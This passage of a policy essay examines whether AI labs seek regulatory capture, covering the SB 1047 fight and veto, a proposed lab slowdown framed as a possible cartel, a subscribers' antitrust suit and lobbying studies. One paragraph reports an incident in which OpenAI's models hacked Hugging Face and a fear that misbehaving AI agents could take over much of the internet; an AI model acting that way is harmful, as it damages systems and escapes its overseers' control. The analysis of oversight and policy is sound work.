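| Drop the duty of cloud companies to check who their customers are | Not adopted |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had wanted. It thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

### "Blatant regulatory capture"

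Anjney Midha, a general partner at a16z, made the charge of capture in June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) argued that nobody had defined the cost of training a model or said whether it included salaries, data or earlier training runs. He said small teams would struggle with such questions, while companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the definitions to suit themselves. He called the result "just blatant regulatory capture" and a regressive tax on innovation.

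The bill's text already settled most of Midha's questions. It counted only computing power, so salaries and data were irrelevant, though it was less clear about earlier training runs. Midha didn't name any company that had shaped the bill. The committee published its list of registered supporters the day before his interview appeared, and no frontier lab was on it. The opponents included at least one group presumably outside the AI industry, the Flasher Barricade Association. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture requires actual industry influence, and Midha offered no evidence of any. His argument works better as a prediction about the Frontier Model Division, which would have written standards in a field where the large labs knew the most.

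The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made a more specific objection: the bill treated "derivative" models, which developers build from existing ones, more leniently than new models, giving companies a reason to build on an incumbent's model instead of training their own. The committee agreed this was a loophole and closed part of it by making developers responsible for derivatives of their own models. But a startup would still usually have had no duties under the bill if it adapted a large lab's model, and all of them if it trained a rival model above the threshold.

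#### Would the threshold have protected startups?

On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered a16z and Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, in a letter titled *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He said that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless", because even young AI companies often spent more than that on training. It said that several of its own startups had raised well over $100 million to train models.

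Money raised is not the same as the computing cost of one model, and very few startups would have reached the threshold. But those few matter most here, because they are the kind of newcomer that an incumbent might want to keep out. A company that raised $1 billion and spent $150 million of it on computing for its first model could have been subject to the bill before it earned anything. Wiener was right about nearly all startups, but not about would-be frontier labs. California's later law, SB 53, avoids this problem for its main duties by using a revenue threshold. Even under SB 1047, compliance costs of $5 million a year would have added only about 3 percent to the $150 million that company spent on computing.

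Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that the bill would cover more and more startups as computers improved. It compared the threshold to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. Those controls had no minimum price, but the bill did, so it would have reached more companies only if they spent more. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model.

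The prediction made more sense for fine-tuned models, because the version of the bill that Andreessen Horowitz was criticising set no minimum cost for them. The final bill added the $10 million minimum. But the firm also claimed that GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 already exceeded the fine-tuning cut-off. The cut-off didn't apply to these models, because their developers had used all the computing power for initial training, not to fine-tune a covered model.

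Its broadest claim was that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way". That was wrong even in June, because the duties fell on "developers", and a company counted as a developer only if it exceeded one of the cut-offs.

#### Open models

Y Combinator warned that requiring developers to run safety tests and be able to shut a model down could amount to a ban on open models. Wiener replied that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled. Andreessen Horowitz noticed that the text limited the duty in this way for derivatives but not for the covered model itself. This was a real flaw, and the legislature fixed it by adding the missing words to the final bill.

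Under SB 1047, a developer could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative of it would cause critical harm. Anybody can fine-tune an open-weight model, and the Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Going by OpenAI's guidance, fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount, is enough to start changing a model's behaviour.

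A closed lab can stop dangerous fine-tuning on its own servers, but an open-weight developer has no such control. Read literally, the bill's final definition of a derivative excluded models fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which would have helped open-weight developers, but the exclusion looks like a drafting mistake. Developers still had to explain how their tests accounted for people removing the safeguards.

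The best evidence that SB 1047 would have favoured some companies over others is that Meta had a lot to lose, because it released the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI and Google sold access to closed models and could have gained from weaker open competition, but they also opposed the bill.

#### Prison, lawsuits and leaving California

Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June version of the bill did require a company to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury, but Wiener pointed out that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the officers who signed would have to swear to very uncertain judgements about risk. It was fair to worry about how cautious this would make them, but that is very different from being jailed for a bad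 forecast. The final bill required a signed statement and did not mention perjury.

Wiener was less accurate about lawsuits. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Even the June version allowed action against an imminent threat, and the final bill allowed fines for property damage far short of a catastrophe. He also called the new liability "profoundly smaller" than what developers already faced. But the bill added its penalties to existing law, so it could not have reduced a covered developer's liability. He was right that a startup below the cut-offs faced no new liability.

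Both sides overstated their case on whether companies would leave the state. Wiener said moving to Texas would not help because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, but Andreessen Horowitz correctly observed that the text contains no such clause. Y Combinator claimed the duties applied only to companies based in California, but the text contains no such limit either. The courts would have had to decide how far the law applied outside the state.

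Wiener could most easily answer Y Combinator's suggestion that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to ordinary software. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but ordinary software does not reach its thresholds of $100 million in training costs and 10^26 training operations.

He also stressed that the large labs had already promised the White House they would do this kind of safety testing. He meant this to show that the bill was reasonable, but it also fits the capture argument. A rule that requires leading firms to do what they already do costs them little, as Salop and Scheffman noted of product standards, and it may cost a newcomer more.

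### Who took which side

Engine, a startup lobbying group, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li shared some of these worries. The main business lobbies also opposed the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

OpenAI's opposition is the most interesting because of what Altman had told the Senate the year before. OpenAI wrote that it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that the federal government should regulate them to protect national security and American competitiveness. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company had not criticised a single provision. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google and Meta also opposed the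 bill and that Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

| Who | When | Position | Main reason or background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | By 18 June 2024 | Opposed | Would entrench the largest developers |
| a16z | 19 June and 2 August | Opposed | Would burden startups and open models |
| Y Combinator | By 1 July | Opposed | Legal risk for developers; harm to open models |
| Anthropic | 23 July | Support if amended | Worthy aims, but too much enforcement before any harm |
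| Anthropic | 21 August | Benefits "likely" exceed costs | Published safety plans, with liability if they prove inadequate |
| OpenAI | 21 August | Opposed | Wanted federal rules |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 22 August | Opposed | Premature; duplicated federal work |
| Google and Meta | Before the veto | Opposed | Might hamper innovation |
| Elon Musk | Before the veto | Cautious support | Had signed a 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models |

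The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. They are the closest match here to the Baptists in the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, who support rules on moral grounds. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argued that the bill would also help startups and academics compete, partly because it included plans for a public computing cluster for them.

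About 120 employees of AI labs signed a statement supporting the bill, some of them against their employer's position. Lab employees often own shares in their company, so if the bill was likely to protect the labs from competition, employees and employers would both have had a reason to support it.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The Assembly passed the amended version by 49 to 15 on 28 August, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved the final text the next day by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though the amendments had weakened it, which suggests the public campaign against it had some effect.

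In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave reasons that had little to do with capture. He mainly objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

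Newsom's objection was nearly the opposite of the accelerationist complaint, since he feared that the bill would miss small companies, while Midha and Andreessen Horowitz feared that it would reach them. A law that met his objection might have regulated small developers of specialised models, for whom the costs of complying would have been a bigger burden than for OpenAI. He shared Andreessen Horowitz's interest in how people use AI, but he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

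### Does the labs' opposition refute the charge?

Three of the largest labs fought SB 1047. The blogger Scott Alexander argues that the bill can therefore hardly have been their scheme to keep competitors out.

Andreessen Horowitz unintentionally strengthened this argument in its August letter to Wiener. The firm wrote that the bill had drawn opposition from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem", but also that the certification rules would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech". These statements can both be true only if most of the big companies had misjudged their own interests or had some other reason to dislike the bill.

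The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is evidence that SB 1047 would not have protected the largest labs from competition, but how strong that evidence is depends on how readily big companies oppose any binding law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 50 percent chance that the bill would protect the labs. They think there is a 10 percent chance that all three companies would oppose a bill that protected them, and a 60 percent chance that all three would oppose one that didn't. Learning that all three opposed it should lower their estimate from 50 percent to about 14 percent. But if big companies resist nearly every binding law, the 10 percent might really be 40 percent, and the estimate would then fall only to 40 percent.

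The higher figure is worth taking seriously because a lab will oppose a bill that it expects to hurt it, even if the bill might hurt its rivals more. The GDPR seems to have helped Google against smaller suppliers, although the largest technology companies had lobbied to weaken it. SB 1047 could likewise have entrenched labs that never wanted it, if customers had come to trust only developers with audited safety protocols. That would have harmed competition, but it would not have been capture by those labs.

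Alexander's argument is strong against the claim that OpenAI, Google and Meta were behind the bill, but weaker against the claim that the bill would have helped them. Midha's phrase "regulatory capture" conflates the two claims.

#### Liability is not licensing

An accelerationist could also reply that SB 1047 was not the kind of rule a company seeking protection would want. A licence delays newcomers and lets its holder point to the government's approval if something goes wrong. SB 1047 offered no such approval. It made labs liable for harm, set fines in proportion to their spending on computing, and voided contract terms that shifted this liability to their customers. A lab could therefore oppose the bill and still favour a federal licence.

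OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a year after Altman had asked for federal licences, is consistent with a preference for licensing over liability. But Altman's 2025 testimony suggests that any such preference didn't last. Still, the labs' opposition to one bill based on audits and liability can't show how they would respond to a different kind of law.

#### Could Anthropic have gained where the others lost?

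Capture can occur even if only part of an industry benefits. Anthropic was the most important company to say anything good about the bill, and it had already published a policy of the kind the bill would require, which it described as the industry's first. It complained that some competitors had no such policy and that others were vague about theirs, and a law would have made them catch up.

The bill's final text gave careful labs some influence over the legal standard. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider whether its safety protocol was better or worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. If Anthropic spent heavily on safety, its rivals might have had to spend more too, or face a greater risk of losing in court. This is a plausible way to raise rivals' costs, and the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is consistent with it.

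Anthropic's requests fit the capture objection much less well. A lab that wanted a barrier to competitors should have defended the Frontier Model Division, with its power to set standards, and pressed for a lower threshold. Anthropic wanted to abolish the agency and let the state only raise the threshold. It also wanted companies to decide what went into their own safety protocols. Its proposed cut-off for fine-tuning would have spared more small companies than the one the legislature adopted. The rivals that would have had to spend more were mainly other large labs, which could afford it.

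Anthropic's support was also lukewarm. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. Musk is even less likely to have backed SB 1047 for commercial gain, because his lab was still trying to catch up with the leaders and a barrier against newcomers might well have hurt it.

One amendment, which removed a pricing rule, does deserve suspicion. The June version of the bill required companies that sold access to covered models or large computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and it banned anticompetitive conduct in setting them. That might have helped a startup that paid more than a larger customer for the same service. The legislature dropped the rule after Anthropic, which sold access to its models, asked it to. Anthropic argued that the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects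 on the market.

Anthropic's request about published prices is the clearest case in the SB 1047 episode of a frontier lab asking for something that would benefit it commercially and getting it. Anthropic may still have been right, since published prices can discourage discounts and make it easier for sellers to coordinate. Other companies could have asked for the same change. The request was for a weaker rule, which would have helped the other large labs and the cloud companies just as much.

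#### The veto

The companies that opposed the bill got what they wanted. In June, a group the Assembly committee described as current and former OpenAI employees had warned that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Someone who thinks SB 1047 would have done more good than harm could reasonably suspect corrosive capture.

Confirming it would require knowing whether the companies changed Newsom's mind. His veto message begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he was certainly thinking about the industry. But he rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He had also signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. Newsom might have vetoed the bill because the companies persuaded him, because he feared losing them,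 or because he sincerely believed it regulated the wrong models.

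## Would an agreed slowdown among the leading labs be a cartel?

SB 1047 would have made developers test and secure their models, but it set no limit on how fast they could build better ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the leading labs negotiate such a limit with one another. Critics said this would be a cartel, a group of competing companies that agree to restrict supply or fix prices so that they all earn more.

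A cartel differs from regulatory capture because it can work without a regulator. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an agreed slowdown would involve capture only if the labs persuaded the government to exempt them from competition law and the exemption harmed the public.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents misbehaving in the same way could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

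He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He thought labs could keep training models, as long as they took enough time to make each one safe and outsiders confirmed that they had.

The plan has three steps. First, each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, to check whether the lab keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the others. Second, labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

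The second step raises the cartel question, and Amodei conceded that parts of it were "legally challenging". According to the Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he wrote that the government need not join the labs' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier, milder request from Anthropic, which asked regulators only to explain which kinds of cooperation existing law allowed.

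### "So you can form a cartel"

Sam Altman agreed within hours that the labs needed to slow down, and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, replied "Dario is right", as Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right*. But Altman disagreed about the waiver. He welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but did not think the labs had to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. That is reasonable for admitting evaluators, which a lab can do without a promise from anyone else, but much less clearly so for agreeing on a speed.

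*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff, a Republican and a Democrat, backed a narrower exemption in July 2026. The bill would let AI labs share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. It would help a lab warn its rivals about a hacking campaign, for example, but would not obviously cover a conversation about how quickly to train the next model.

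David Sacks, who had left his White House post but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the labs to go ahead and slow down by themselves, but he objected to what they wanted in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes a company pay when its product does harm.

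Sacks is right that no law prevents a lab from immediately holding back its next model if it thinks the model is too dangerous. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If Anthropic and OpenAI took that literally and agreed with each other, they would need the legal protection he wanted to deny them.

President Trump rejected the proposal for nearly the opposite reason to Sacks, who thought the labs would profit from it. Trump called it a "sick conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Senator Josh Hawley, who had proposed a licensing law with Senator Blumenthal in 2023, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law.

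Critics of monopoly were just as suspicious, though many of them want more regulation. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an exemption as "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly essay, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They still wanted the labs to keep talking about safety, and proposed a way to organise the talks until Washington had better leaders.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's fears are genuine but doesn't want him to decide what to do about them. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic because it would make other labs do what Anthropic already does.

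Karpf is particularly doubtful about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government sends them and can fine a bank that ignores them. He says evaluators who depend on a lab's goodwill, and earn a fifth of what the lab employees beside them earn, will eventually apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

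This is a strong objection to voluntary monitoring, but Karpf goes too far when he says Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he outlined a law that would require the evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. One can still object that he is choosing the law's contents, as Altman offered to help choose the staff of a licensing agency.

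### What antitrust law forbids

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why an agreed slowdown carries antitrust risk for the labs. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually judge an agreement between competitors by weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some agreements as illegal whatever the justification, and a promise among rivals to limit output is a standard example. An agreement to develop or release AI models more slowly looks a lot like a promise to limit output.

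The labs would presumably answer that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that such competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the labs, but he wouldn't advise a lab to count on it.

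The labs' legal risk depends on the kind of slowdown. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but high if the labs sign a contract to pause. They could also each hire the same auditor to run the tests and order the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

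A slowdown is more likely to last if the labs make firm commitments, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement. Cartels also have to prevent cheating, since each member can gain by secretly selling more than its share. Evaluators who report whether every lab is keeping to the agreed pace would therefore be as useful to a cartel as to an honest safety pact. Talks about pace are risky even if nobody signs anything, because each lab could learn when its competitors plan to release their next models. Yandle worried about something similar in 2023, when governments began to invite AI companies to cooperate with officials.

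A waiver might also protect the labs less than Amodei hoped. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could, and customers can claim three times their losses. Congress could remove the danger by passing an exemption. It could also order labs to stop when their models reach certain capabilities. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The slowdown would then be an ordinary safety rule, and people could still ask whether the labs had shaped it to suit themselves.

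In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption but thought government guidance would help. One warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the frontier labs had already shown their incentives were wrong, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. The Chamber published only a selection of anonymous answers, without a count, so they give only a rough idea of what specialists think. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law gives the labs more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests.

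### Who would profit?

An ordinary cartel cuts production so that it can charge more. A slowdown would not limit sales of the labs' current models, so any extra profit would most likely come from spending less on research. Frontier labs spend enormous sums on better models, and much of that spending only keeps them from falling behind one another. If they all agreed to spend less, each would save money without losing customers to the others.

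The labs would keep that gain only if the companies trailing them slowed down too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leading lab spends $6 billion a year on research. Before research costs, it earns $10 billion a year when it is six months ahead of its followers and $4 billion when they have caught up, with earnings falling steadily as the lead shrinks. A slowdown halves the lab's pace and its research spending, and applies to any follower that reaches the frontier.

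| Who slows down | Lead after one year | Leading lab's profit, first year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Six months | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Leaders and followers | Unchanged | $7 billion | $7 billion |
| Leaders only | None | $4 billion | $1 billion |

If everyone slows down, the leading lab's profit rises by 75 percent and stays there. Its followers also need a year, instead of six months, to reach the leader's current position. This is effectively a cartel, and it benefits the leaders more than most cartels do because it holds back companies that never agreed to join. If only the leaders slow down, they gain nothing in the first year and lose three-quarters of their profit in the second.

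The table assumes that the labs keep what they save, but Amodei wants them to use the time for safety research. If a lab spent the whole $3 billion on that, its profit would stay at $4 billion under a slowdown that bound everyone. Under a slowdown that bound only the leaders, its profit would fall to $1 billion in the first year and then to a loss of $2 billion. The labs' research budgets would therefore help show whether they were acting as a cartel, because a cartel would keep the savings.

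Customers would wait longer for better models in either case. But if the labs behind the leaders could keep advancing, customers would soon have more companies to choose from, probably at lower prices. These figures exclude the value of avoiding a disaster, which could outweigh the harm to customers.

### Which version did Amodei want?

Amodei had answered this in August, before his essay, in a public exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that many people in Silicon Valley use "regulation" as shorthand for capture, which he thought too simple. Discussing the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", he said that Anthropic's preferred way of carrying it out would slow the very best models while "not constraining those who are catching up". He added that this would hurt the frontier labs' business and help their challengers, including developers of open-weight models. This case is the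 bottom row of the table.

Amodei's September essay is more ambiguous. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give the labs time for safety work without their "sacrificing commercial advantage". The leaders would surely lose some of that advantage if followers were free to catch up. He may have meant only that no lab would fall behind the others that had agreed to slow down, which would fit what he wrote in August. But a reader who already suspects a cartel will notice that a lab could also keep its advantage by slowing its followers.

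The second step of Amodei's plan, as he summarised it, also doesn't say which companies count as frontier labs, how much they should slow down, or how anyone would measure their progress. The choice of measure matters a good deal. A limit on the computing power used for training would save the labs the most money. A limit on release dates would most directly restrict what customers can buy. A minimum period for safety testing would be the easiest to justify, though it could also hold up a newcomer if it applied to every model. In November he still called his proposals for a law "an early outline".

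The most important labs trailing the leaders may be Chinese, and no agreement among American labs can bind them. Amodei wrote in November that American labs were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A year at half speed would use up six months of that lead, so a cartel of American labs could lose its advantage quite quickly. His plan also includes "holding the line on export controls", which limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. An accelerationist could fairly point out that this would hold back some of the American labs' strongest competitors while the American labs slowed down. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and someone who cared only about that would want the same controls.

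### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay came out, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, so that subscribers would get less for their money. They wanted to represent paying subscribers across the country and asked for triple damages and an order to stop the slowdown.

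According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs had no leaked documents or secret witnesses. Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

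On the public record alone, the agreement looks thin. Musk's three words commit SpaceXAI to nothing specific. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is more definite, but admitting them doesn't in itself slow a lab down. The most useful evidence for the subscribers may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers' case would be much stronger if the companies had spent those weeks discussing when to release models rather than how to test them, since discussing tests is far from fixing a pace.

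The subscribers complain that the companies went ahead without regulation or an exemption from Congress. They do not object to the companies asking for either, and they do not accuse them of inventing the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between such companies controlled its safety.

We are therefore unlikely to learn from the case whether the labs wanted a slowdown for safety or for profit. If the court follows the engineers' case, it may refuse to consider safety at all, and the labs could lose even if their motives were good. They could also win because they never reached a firm agreement, which wouldn't show that the agreement they had in mind was harmless.

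### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had done roughly what Sacks told it to do and delayed training its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had no waiver and did not need one, because it made the decision alone.

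The delay is some evidence against the cartel theory. A company that wants to profit from a joint slowdown should wait until its rivals have committed, because pausing first gives them a chance to get ahead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would be nearly half of a three-month lead. One reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work. A cartel member would have no reason to do that. The evidence is limited, though, because Anthropic might have wanted better security before a large training run anyway, and smaller research projects continued during the delay.

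Six weeks may also be far too short to make AI much safer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop, called Amodei's second essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects governments would have to negotiate an international deal. If he is right, an antitrust waiver for a few American companies would not allow enough time either.

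## What do lobbying and money reveal about the rules companies want?

The causes a company funds are usually a better guide to the rules it wants than what its executives tell a Senate committee, because they give up nothing by praising regulation there. In the 2026 midterm elections, the AI industry's biggest political fund pushed for lighter rules, and a rival network with money from Anthropic pushed for stricter ones. This spending shows what each side wanted, but it would take more evidence to show that either achieved regulatory capture.

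### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss require anyone who alleges capture to show intent and effective action by the industry. The accuser must also define the public interest specifically enough that someone could show the definition to be wrong, and give evidence that policy moved away from that interest.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that with age it would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested man expected to happen.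 Much of the evidence about AI lobbying has the same limitation.

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could look for the public interest in the statutes a legislature has passed, so that capture means bending policy away from what the law intended. This definition works well for an agency that neglects its own statute, as the offshore drilling regulator did before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. It works less well when companies lobby over what the statute will say, which is mostly what AI companies have been doing.

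### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when neither the United States nor the European Union had a general-purpose AI law in force. They spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time, so the results describe how outsiders saw the companies.

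In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, for instance by telling them that regulation would make America lose a race with China. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none.

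Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone was earning about $7 billion a year by late 2025. The other said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". That reason still holds for paperwork requirements, but not for a long wait for a license.

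A former congressional staffer offered an explanation closer to the accelerationists' own. The staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they spend nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up. Salop and Scheffman described companies using product standards in the same way.

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned that accusations made mid-debate can be premature. Seventeen interviews can't measure how common an opinion is, and people who work in advocacy and policy research may notice lobbying against rules more readily than lobbying for them. Still, many of these experts belong to the community that accelerationists call naive, and they were already worried about the companies' influence.

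### Influence through expertise

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also shape the law through their safety work. They describe a circular argument in which companies present model evaluations, the tests that labs run for dangerous capabilities, as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too new to write into law. During the fight over SB 1047, Anthropic argued that the "nascency" of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the same science nascent a year before.

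The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to act on and still too crude to put in a statute. Yew and Judge describe how capture could happen, and they say they are not arguing that the safety techniques fail. But California's SB 53 later required large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that several had been writing voluntarily, so if those frameworks were meant to prevent binding law, they did not succeed there.

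Their best example comes from Europe. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's tests because the result matches the request. But other people wanted the exemption too, and LeCun and Ng would say that it served the public by protecting open models from rules written for closed ones. One would have to settle whether it did before calling the exemption capture.

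Another worry is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that only the companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in the written comments that anyone can send to a federal agency. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

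In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many. Businesses cited websites far more often than research papers. They did not cite themselves unusually often. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, who included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little sign of information capture through public comments alone.

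That is a useful corrective, but their method could have missed some of what they were looking for. They removed any reports attached to comments, where a company that wanted to swamp an agency might put its technical material. They also counted trade associations separately from businesses, although the associations usually speak for businesses and cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate businesses did. A citation count also can't show whose comments changed the final rule. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony, so companies may have better places to make their case than in comments.

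In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach, searching news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence. They found 27 established patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. The catalogue of methods doesn't show how often they worked, and Noll's warning about searches for winners also applies to searches for influence.

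### Money in the 2026 elections

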